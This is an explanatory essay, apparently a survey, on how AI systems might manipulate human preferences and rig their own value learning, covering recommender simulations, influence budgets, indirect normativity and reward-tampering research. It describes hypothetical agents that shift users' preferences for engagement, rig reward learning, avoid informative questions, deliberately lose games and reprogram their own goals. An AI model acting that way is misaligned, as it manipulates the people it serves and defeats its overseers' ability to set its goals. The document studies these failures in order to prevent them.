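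Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. These preferences shifted partly towards ones that would be easily satisfied by the content the user expected to see, following a model from economics. Users' choices became less random when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could score higher by moving them there. Some recommenders maximised their score for only the next step, while others used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the longer term.

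| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it drove users away from their initial preferences and into one region of the circle. The content it got them to choose was worth almost nothing by their original preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines and raised the total of the three scores from about 6 to about 16. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total, so the increase isn't surprising. The fall in engagement of nearly 30% is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that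 earns money from engagement would probably notice it.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. In practice, designers would have only the learned model, so the study also trained long-term recommenders inside that model and used it to estimate the scores. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but they were much too high for the unpenalised ones. For the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, the estimated score by natural preferences was 2.05 and the true score was −1.09. For an unpenalised recommender trained inside the model, the estimated total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. Such errors may have little effect on choosing the better of two recommenders, but they are a serious problem when checking whether a recommender stays within a fixed limit.

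Real users would be harder to forecast, since their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the method needs a reasonably accurate rule for how they choose. They have also usually spent years with earlier recommenders, so a baseline that starts today would count those systems' effects as part of the users' natural state. The study therefore outlines a way to "turn back time". One network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and another forecasts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start. Nobody can check the result directly, because no user lives through both histories.

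### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran put hard limits on the distance. At each time, they compare the average preferences expected under the AI's policy with the average expected under the baseline. The gap may never exceed δmax, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget, B. A budget permits any kind of influence as long as there is little of it, whereas some other proposals have the AI learn as if from a fixed safe policy, or hold preferences fixed along one causal path.

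Suppose Ana's taste for public life is a number from 0 to 1, with invented values as follows.

| Time | Baseline | With the AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The gaps add up to 0.22, so a budget of 0.20 rules this policy out. If the designers compared Ana with her initial 0.50 instead, the total would be 0.28, and the baseline would score 0.06 even though it involves no AI.

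The policy also breaks a per-step limit of 0.10, because the last gap is 0.16. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far Ana may be from the baseline at any one time. The gap grew by only 0.10 in the last step, so a limit of 0.10 on its growth would have allowed the policy.

Adding up the gaps makes the total depend heavily on how long a change lasts. Under the budget of 0.20, an AI could move Ana by 0.19 for a single step, if the per-step limit allowed it and she then returned to the baseline. But a lasting change of 0.02 would use up the budget in ten steps and exceed it at the eleventh. This may be right for harmful changes, which are worse when permanent. But if designers keep extending the period without raising the budget, they will eventually prohibit any permanent effect, however small.

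Comparing averages can miss a large influence. Suppose Ana would certainly stay at 0.5 without the AI, and the AI's policy is equally likely to leave her at 0.1 or 0.9. Her average is 0.5 either way, so the measured influence is zero, even though the AI is certain to move her by 0.4. The DR-MDP's test would detect this influence because it compares the whole range of possibilities. A budget based on the average distance moved across the possible outcomes would also detect it, since that average is 0.4.

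### The world without the AI

A world without the AI still contains advertisers, propagandists and other people's AIs, so the baseline includes their influence. Suppose that without the AI, a cult would recruit Ana and raise her devotion to its leader from 0.1 to 0.9. An AI that warns her and keeps her devotion at 0.1 has a measured influence of 0.8, while one that recruits her for the cult at the same pace has a measured influence of zero.

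Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people are already on a harmful course, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. They would let the baseline depend on the context. For an AI that teaches, it could be a human tutor, so that the AI would be allowed to change a student about as much as a tutor would. This seems sensible, but somebody then has to decide which tutor. A strict tutor and an indulgent one would leave the same student with different preferences, so the AI's measured influence would depend on which one the designers chose. Kanwal and Tran reply that any account of preference change needs value judgements, and that it is better to make them explicit. That is a fair defence of the budget, but the budget then loses the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which preferences are good.

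"Without the AI" could also mean either that only Ana lacks it or that nobody has it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Such an experiment can measure a baseline for individuals, but the participants still lived among people who used Facebook, so it can't measure what they would have wanted if Facebook had never existed. For an AI that might transform a whole society, a comparison with a world where nobody has it seems more relevant, and no experiment can provide that.

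The random recommender has a similar problem. It removes the recommender's choices but leaves the catalogue, and if propagandists wrote most of the catalogue, a random selection from it is mostly propaganda. In the simulation, users shown random slates also drifted, but in the opposite direction from users shown slates by the unpenalised recommenders. Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts "safe", meaning that things shouldn't go too badly for people who stay near them, but don't claim that the shifts are good. A large departure from them is supposed to prompt an investigation, and even a rough baseline can help with that. The baseline is harder to defend as a penalty in training, because the recommender then learns to avoid the departure and nobody investigates whether it would have been good.

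A small budget would also block changes that people would welcome. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' educational preferences can depend on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. Suppose Ana dislikes public life because she thinks it consists of speeches, and the AI tells her truthfully that it is mostly committee work, which she loves. If this moves her to 0.58 and then 0.70, it exceeds the budget just as flattery would. Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that an AI must not worsen people's factual errors and may help reduce them, but an AI that follows this rule must still stay within the budget.

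One remedy is to measure the distance between Ana's extrapolated preferences with and without the AI. Extrapolation already includes the facts she would learn, so telling her about the committees would not count as influence. Flattery that changed what she cared about still would. But this works only if the AI can't influence the extrapolation.

### Thinking where the AI cannot reach

Isolated deliberation applies the idea of a baseline to the extrapolation. Instead of asking what Fred would want in a world without the AI, it asks what he would conclude if he thought for a long time in a setting the AI can't affect. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a precise version. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way of finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. The construction has three parts:

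1. Define a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. Specify a hypothetical environment in which the modelled person has powerful resources and can deliberate.
3. Adopt whatever values the person eventually settles on.

The definition specifies an answer even if nobody builds the environment or runs the model, just as "the billionth digit of pi" specifies a digit that most people have never seen. The AI acts on its best estimate of that answer. Changing the real Fred doesn't help the AI, because the definition refers to a model of him fixed beforehand. In the earlier notation, the AI follows E(s), and neither E nor s depends on its actions.

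The isolated person has to do nearly all the philosophy, including deciding what is good and how to weigh one good against another. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* uses a similar definition, in which the value of a possible world is how good one would judge it after idealised reflection. It argues that people can also leave it to an AI to understand decision theory, including what it means to ask how good the world would be if the AI took a given action.

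*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, objects that this only postpones the problem. Postponement is part of the purpose, though. A LessWrong discussion of the idea, *formalizing value extrapolation*, argues that people who face a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. This is a real advantage, because people make mistakes when they do philosophy in a hurry. Christiano still didn't consider the construction an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

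The brain model can't be postponed. A formal definition might identify Fred as the shortest computer program that reproduces his behaviour. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best such program will essentially describe the whole universe. We would then learn nothing about Fred alone, and he would not be isolated, because the world in the program might contain the AI. Christiano saw a similar hazard if another agent with far greater resources is simulating Fred. The definition might then pick out the simulated Fred, and that agent could decide what he concluded.

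### Influence without contact

Isolation prevents the AI from sending Fred messages, but Fred can still think about the AI. In one version of the construction, he produces a number instead of writing down a general goal, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. For the number to depend on how well the AI behaves, Fred has to work out what the AI does, perhaps by modelling it on his powerful computers. A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that an AI could exploit this to get the hypothetical person to produce a definition that was easy to satisfy. The reader called this "acausal control", meaning that the AI affects Fred's answer through his reasoning about it, without any signal passing between them.

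For example, the AI might fill the real world with arguments designed for anyone who models it in detail. Fred would find them as soon as he looked closely at his model, and they could mislead him just as they could mislead someone in the real world. The reader thought this was a strong objection to indirect normativity as a whole, whatever form the person's answer was supposed to take.

The reply was that the AI doesn't control the person's program if that program doesn't listen to the AI. This is true of a Fred who settles on general principles and never models the AI, because he gives it nothing to exploit. But he must then do without knowledge he could get only by examining the outside world, much of which the AI has likely affected. He also has to choose not to look, even though he has unlimited time and very good computers.

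Fred might also infer from his odd surroundings that he is a model and that an AI will act on what he says. He could then use his answer to bargain, or to demand that the AI keep modelled people like him running forever. Keeping the AI out doesn't remove this incentive, because Fred has it as long as he believes his answer matters.

### What the isolated person lacks

Somebody also has to decide what to isolate and where to put it. Alex Flint has devised four thought experiments about CEV that make these decisions look difficult:

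- **A robot vacuum cleaner** has a map of a house, a goal and a method of planning. Give it a map of the whole Earth and a better planner, and it will sweep the Earth, but it will never reconsider whether floors matter. People can apparently revise their goals as they learn more about the world, and Flint thinks we don't know what makes them different.
- **An AI extrapolates a wise person**, asks what that person would dream about, and acts on the dreams. This seems a bad idea, but CEV's literature doesn't explain why desires are a better guide than dreams.
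- **A simple model of Flint's tweets** records how often each word follows another. It surely contains too little of him to become wise. A modern language model trained on somebody's tweets contains more, but there is no known test for whether it contains enough.
- **Researchers in another history believe in astrology.** They build a simulated world for their extrapolated person and adjust it until the planets govern people's lives, because they think this makes it accurate. The person lives there for ages and finds astrology confirmed every time.

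The astrology case is the most serious problem for isolation. In the real world, a believer in horoscopes can notice that they keep failing. In the simulation, the designers' mistaken belief is built in as a law of nature, so longer deliberation only provides more evidence for it. The setup passes the test of isolation because the AI has no influence on the person, but the designers unknowingly have a great deal. Flint adds that builders of CEV are not supposed to inspect the result and reject it if it looks strange, since real wisdom might look strange too. They would therefore find it hard to tell a wise answer from a nonsensical one.

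In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the AI's initial principles only have to be good enough to start with, because they are meant to allow fundamental correction as research on the inside proceeds. This would help with mistakes that the isolated researchers can discover, but might not with astrology, since every observation they could make would support it.

Another answer is to have a simpler AI work out the details first, by examining what its builders mean when they ask for CEV. Flint replies that if the builders don't know what can become wise, or what environment it needs, the AI will find that they have no clear idea of what they're asking for. He suspects that every attempt to use future wisdom requires some wisdom in the present.

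One reader defended these indirect approaches, arguing that writing down a definition of goodness directly seems hopeless, having an AI learn people's values seems less so, and giving the AI feedback on how well it learns them seems better still. They conceded that all three approaches fail without enough good information at each level. But even if a definition of goodness were correct, whoever installed it would be imposing it on everyone else, much as if they had installed a dictator who happens to be good.

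Isolation could also be less severe. A LessWrong commenter argued that the process that defines a person's preferences should be one the person would choose, and that it might look a lot like living a life. Even a superintelligence might have to simulate such a life in detail to learn the outcome, and the simulation could then matter morally as much as the life itself. If the person wanted company, the process would need to include a whole society. Other people could correct many of the mistakes a solitary Fred would miss, but they could also flatter, recruit and mislead him, and the designers would have to decide whom to include.

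## Influence as the power to steer what the AI learns

Influence can also be defined as the AI's power to steer its own conclusions about what to aim for. Suppose an AI has to find out whether Ana prefers public life. It could ask her at the end of an exhausting day, or ask her sister. Ana's preferences may be the same either way, so comparing them with a baseline would reveal no influence on her, even though the AI could have picked the answer by choosing when and whom to ask.

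This power matters most when an AI learns its goal and pursues it at the same time, because it can then treat people's answers as something to optimise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two tests for such an AI's learning process. The process is "unriggable" if the AI can't push the expected result in any direction, and "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on facts about the environment.

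### Two tests for a learning process

The definitions need some notation:

- A complete history, h, lists everything the AI does and everything it observes in return.
- An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after each action. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that gives each one a probability.
- A learning process, ρ, takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function, P(R | h, ρ).

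Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the AI gives them after history h. The process is **unriggable** if, from any point h₀ in a history, the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | h₀, π, ξ) e(h),

is the same for every policy π.

The process is **uninfluenceable** if some rule η gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that for every complete history

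P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The AI's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but only the environment determines the goal.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The AI can choose what evidence to look for, but the probability of each environment, averaged over everything the AI might observe, stays the same. The expected probability of R is therefore Σ_μ P(μ | h₀, ξ) P(R | η, μ), which doesn't depend on the policy π.

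The reverse doesn't hold, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. A child who adopts the banker's reward function will score 10, and one who adopts the doctor's will score 1. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents might say.

| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
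|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

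The middle row passes the weaker test because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is the right goal after asking the mother, or that medicine is after asking the father. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the rule η would have to make banking the right goal and also make medicine the right goal in the same environment, which is impossible.

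A learning process that passes only the weaker test can still allow serious manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then deliberately loses. A budget based on average preferences likewise misses influence that leaves the average unchanged.

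### Cake or death

The idea goes back to 2015, when Armstrong called the problem "motivated value selection". An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and these can affect how it learns the rest. His main example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which it should do, which will settle the question.

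A naive agent judges its future actions by its present, undecided values, under which each cake and each death is worth half a point. If it asks, it will produce either one cake or three deaths, for an expected score of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5, or 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

One correction is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will have at the time. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3, or 2, and the agent asks. But if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values count as undecided until someone tells it the answer, so it avoids asking.

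To prevent this, Armstrong proposed a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's current probability for each possible set of values must equal the probability it expects to assign later, whatever it does in the meantime. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move its probability for cake from one half to 0 or 1. But if the agent can predict the answer, its current probabilities must already reflect that answer.

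Armstrong found that this rule was not enough. Suppose the agent can produce either three of one (cake or death) or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. Someone reliable is about to tell it that the right goal is the harder one. Hearing this would leave the expected probability of each goal at one half, since either could be the harder one, but it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to require that the agent's actions not change the expected probability of any values *given any fact*.

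The stronger rule would also have forbidden the swap in the chess example, because given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the agent will want white to win from 1 to 0. If the "fact" is a full description of the environment, the rule nearly requires the process to be uninfluenceable. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied the rule, and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

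He offered a cruder alternative, in which the agent gets compensation whenever its values change. If it moves from utility function u to v, the designers subtract what it expects to gain under v and add what it would have expected under u. The agent then has no reason to seek or resist the change. But it also doesn't care about its future values before they change, so it would ruin anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. For example, an AI about to learn that Ana loves her garden might pave it over the day before if that brought a small gain.

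### Losing under every goal

Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable learner may choose a course of action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the AI 1 point under both reward functions.

| Action | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Score under that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
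| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. But the child asks the mother, because that gives a reward of 9 instead of 1. An AI that learned Ana's wishes in this way might make both of her possible lives a little worse if doing so led it to learn that she wants the one that is easier to provide.

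Under an unriggable process, the best policy is never certain to score worse than some other policy under every reward function. Under a riggable process, this doesn't always happen, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when someone could relabel its reward functions, while preserving the weighted averages between them, so that it would happen.

They also prove a partial equivalence between the two tests. If the set of possible environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history. Because the averages match, the same behaviour is best under both processes.

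For the child with four equally likely environments, the matching process uses odd goals. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1½ times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped, and if they would disagree, the goal is an equal mixture of the two reward functions. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the goals for those two cases is exactly the banker's reward function.

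The theorem doesn't guarantee that an uninfluenceable process learns the right goal. The chess player's process is unriggable, so some uninfluenceable process also recommends making the swap and losing on purpose. An uninfluenceable process bases the goal on facts the AI can't change, but they might be the wrong facts. For example, an AI that would give Ana a public career if a comet passed overhead tonight, and a quiet life otherwise, would pass both tests.

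### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a version of the career example. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares, and each move costs 0.1. Money one square north of the start is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. The first parent the agent reaches settles its goal. If it reaches neither, it gives each goal a probability of one half.

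They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They scored both agents by treating the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its true score | Counterfactual agent | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
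| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Four equally likely combinations | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but must hear it before the answer counts, so it wastes four moves. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking so that it can keep half the weight on the banker's goal, and it credits itself with 4.9, although its true score is −0.1. This process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can choose to remain undecided.

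In the third row, the standard agent expects 5.2 from asking the father, who is closer. It scores only 2.45 on average because he disagrees half the time with the mother, whose answer is treated as correct. That choice favours the counterfactual agent here, and someone who trusted the father would score the agents differently. The first two rows are stronger evidence against riggable learning. In the first, the standard agent takes a detour that is wasteful under either goal, and in the second it ignores an answer that both parents agree on.

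### Two repairs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable process, explaining the term to mean that the expected result doesn't depend on the AI's actions. This is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' definition of "unriggable" than to their stricter definition of "uninfluenceable", which both designs aim to meet.

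The first is **direct learning**, in which the AI treats the person's preferences as a fixed fact that it can't observe, and everything the person says or does as evidence about that fact. Changing Ana's answers can't change the fact, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. In one of the paper's examples, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds but have mistakenly programmed it to collect rocks. A user can correct the mistake if the agent goes to see them. An ordinary agent reprograms itself to value both rocks and diamonds and collects everything. A direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

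Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only reason to affect the evidence is to make it more informative. This result assumes that the evidence does not itself change the world, give the AI information about how the world works apart from the person's preferences, or directly earn reward. Real conversations often break the first assumption. For example, if Ana says she wants public life, her employer may hear about it and offer her a post.

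Direct learning also needs a rule for interpreting the evidence. Because the AI never observes the preferences, it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose the AI starts out 50% confident that Ana prefers the career, and believes she reports her preference correctly 90% of the time. If she says "career", its confidence should rise to 90%. But if the AI has run a campaign that would make her say "career" whatever she preferred, her answer is not evidence of her preference, and its confidence should stay at 50%. If its rule doesn't account for the campaign, its confidence will rise to 90% anyway.

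Whether this error gives the AI a motive to run the campaign depends on how it predicts her answers. If it predicts them with the same faulty rule, it will expect the campaign to make no difference. But if it predicts them with an accurate model and interprets them with a crude one, it can foresee that the campaign will take it to 90%. It can then rig its own learning while formally treating her preferences as a fixed fact.

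The other repair is **counterfactual learning**. The AI aims at what it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a goal written in an envelope. An AI told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. One told to pursue what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched it on can still write in it, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. In symbols, a safe policy π gives each environment the rule

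P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

For Ana, the safe policy might be to read her a prepared list of questions and do nothing else. The AI then doesn't need a rule from its designers for interpreting tampered answers, because it aims at the answers she would have given without tampering. It can estimate those answers if people respond in the same stable way in the real and hypothetical cases. But someone has to choose the safe policy, which raises the same difficulties as choosing any other baseline.

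Both repairs can make an AI ignore real changes in what people want. Ana might decide she wants public life after the AI truthfully tells her that it is mostly committee work. A counterfactual learner will disregard her decision unless the safe policy would also have told her this. A direct learner will disregard anything it wrongly judges uninformative. Both learners also have a reason to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that they could interrogate people by force to get it.

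Armstrong and colleagues suggest making the AI indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that people can replace the process if it starts to go wrong. The indifference matters because they think a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

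### When there is no fact yet

Direct learning works best for something like Fred's diamond, which is in box B whatever the AI does. A person's extrapolated preferences, by contrast, may not exist before anyone extrapolates them. They do exist if a definition fixes both the procedure and the person's starting state, as Christiano's does. But if the procedure leaves any choices to the AI, those choices are actions in the learning process.

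An AI that chooses the order of the two arguments in the earlier example can therefore rig the extrapolation without affecting the real person. The designers could make the process uninfluenceable by fixing the order, or by averaging the two results, 0.625 and 0.35, to get 0.4875. But the person would not hold that averaged view after hearing the arguments in either order, and the definition of uninfluenceable learning does not imply that it is the right answer.

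Ana's choice between two self-reinforcing lives raises a similar problem. An AI can learn what she would endorse after each life without influencing either fact, but still not know which life to arrange. It could instead look for any wishes she has now about how to settle such questions.

### Changed minds and overridden ones

Even when a person has definite preferences, their behaviour may not reveal them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An AI that sees only behaviour has to infer both the reward function and the planner at once.

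Any reward function fits any behaviour if we assume a strange enough planner. If Ana always chooses quiet evenings, she may like them and choose well. She may also hate them and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act out of habit. More observations of her choices don't show which is true, since all three explanations predict everything she does.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always plans to fail, adds almost nothing to its length. They also argue, without a proof, that the explanations people would find sensible are longer than the absurd ones. What counts as a reasonable language is an open question, but the result is a serious obstacle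 for anyone hoping to learn what people want just by collecting enough data.

An appendix applies the same approach to manipulation. Suppose an AI can leave Ana alone, in which case she pursues a quiet life, or intervene so that she pursues a public career. Three explanations fit what she does in both cases:

| What her values are | How she plans | What the intervention did |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet life if left alone, career after the intervention | Rationally throughout | Changed her mind |
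| Quiet life throughout | Rationally only if left alone | Overrode her values |
| Quiet life if left alone, career after the intervention | Rationally only if left alone | Overrode her planning, but happened to make her pursue her new values |

Her behaviour can rule out only the fourth combination, in which she always wants a quiet life and always plans rationally, because she would then never pursue the career. To choose among the other three, the AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as that a drug can't give someone a reason to change their values.

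One proposed definition of overriding uses regret, meaning how much worse a person does by a given reward function than they could have done. An AI overrides Ana's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. Applying this definition requires already knowing her reward function. The definition also has no natural baseline, so if Ana is sometimes irrational and the AI doesn't make her perfectly rational, the resulting regret counts as an override too.

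An uncertain AI may have reason to override someone even when it is almost certain of her original values. Suppose it is 99% sure that Ana will value a quiet life whether or not it intervenes, and sees a 1% chance that intervening would change her values. Leaving her alone scores 5 in both cases. Intervening scores 4.98 by her original values and 10 by the new ones, so its expected score is 0.99 × 4.98 + 0.01 × 10, or about 5.03. The AI intervenes because it can choose new values for her that are easy to satisfy while only slightly lowering her score by the old ones.

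Yudkowsky's procedure for extrapolating volition uses knowledge of the person's brain as well as their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would help. Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. If she works out the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she judges Bob's hand from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. But detecting this difference in her brain also requires assumptions about what its internal states mean.

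### Assistants with hidden goals

More recent research has developed direct learning much further, mostly through assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the hidden reward. That is far more possibilities than in the choice between banking and medicine, but the AI still can't change the setting it is trying to discover.

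Some models let preferences change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person may have a different preference in every round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. An assistant could track Ana's change from loving quiet to loving crowds, but it could not cause that change. A proof that an assistant does well in this model therefore does not show how it would behave if it could affect the sequence.

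People may also change their behaviour because they are getting better at pursuing the same goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that watches someone who is still learning to act well, and proves guarantees for some methods and settings and impossibility results for others. It assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed. This suits a beginner whose early mistakes shouldn't count as preferences, but an AI that made the same assumption about Ana might mistake a real change in preferences for improved skill.

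*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one example of the extra information an AI needs: a reward function can be identified exactly if a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. Someone would have to know of such a policy for Ana before the AI could use this result. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such identification results typically assume that behaviour is stable and doesn't respond to how the data is collected. The paper is about AI models that know they are being tested, but people who know that an AI is extrapolating their preferences could break the assumption in the same way.

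*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on passive observation. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Longer records of the same kind don't help. Reliable statements from the person can help, and so can interventions, but both also give an AI opportunities to influence the person. A question that would distinguish between two possible Anas might prompt her to consider the matter for the first time.

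Researchers sometimes influence people's answers to make learning easier. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes randomised experiments on people who compare short stretches of an AI's behaviour. In one, researchers trained participants to judge each stretch by a particular formula, so their answers would better fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. The true reward function stayed fixed because the researchers had taught it to them beforehand. Nobody could fix Ana's preferences in this way, and teaching her how to express them might also change them.

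## Influence defined by the AI's incentives and intentions

Nearly everything that happens to people changes them a little, including conversations with others who want nothing from them. A definition that counts every effect an AI has on someone's preferences therefore includes many effects that nobody objects to. On a narrower view, the AI is at fault when it changes someone's preferences because it benefits from the change. In the earlier example of Ann's field, the AI runs its campaign because it scores higher if Ann loves car parks. If the noise of its lorries had changed her tastes just as much, that might also have been bad for her, but it would have been an accident.

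This view is attractive in practice because designers usually know what they reward an AI for, even when they can't say which preferences would be good for Ana or how her preferences would have developed without the AI.

### A path through the person's preferences

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram to look for such rewards. One node stands for the AI's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest for other relevant features of the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

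One example is a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the reader's opinions, which affect later clicks. The indirect path can give the system what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinions. For example, an emotional reader's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

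Under the exact definition, an AI has a control incentive over a variable X if its effect on X would matter to its utility if it could choose that effect separately from all its others. Formally, let U be the utility, d a possible decision, and U(X_d) the utility the AI would get if it behaved as it does but X took the value it would have had under d. Given what the AI observes, it has a control incentive over X if the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ under every optimal policy.

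Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X, meaning that some choice of numbers would produce one, exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility. The numbers in a real case may not produce the incentive, so the test can prove that a design is free of it but can't prove that it exists in practice or measure its strength. The test also depends on the diagram being correct.

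The rule E(s(a)) fails this test because the AI's act affects Ann's later preferences, which determine its score. E(s) removes this path but can leave another. If Ann wants a wood today but would later tire of the trees and cut them down, the AI has a reason to keep her fond of them.

For the system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. Changing the reader's opinions would then no longer affect the reward. But the model must predict what the reader would click on with those original opinions. If it learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions will include that change. One remedy might be to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

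### Acting as if preferences had followed their natural course

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are a likely example, since designers may have no acceptable way to rank them. Farquhar and colleagues would remove the AI's incentive to control such beliefs rather than tell it which ones to promote.

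A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an act that don't pass through the delicate part. The usual objective scores an act a by U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the person's preferences after a. The path-specific objective scores it by U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the preferences the person would have had after a default act ā.

| Item | Clicks, given the tastes it produces | Clicks, if tastes follow their natural course |
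|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% |
| Y | 60% | 60% |

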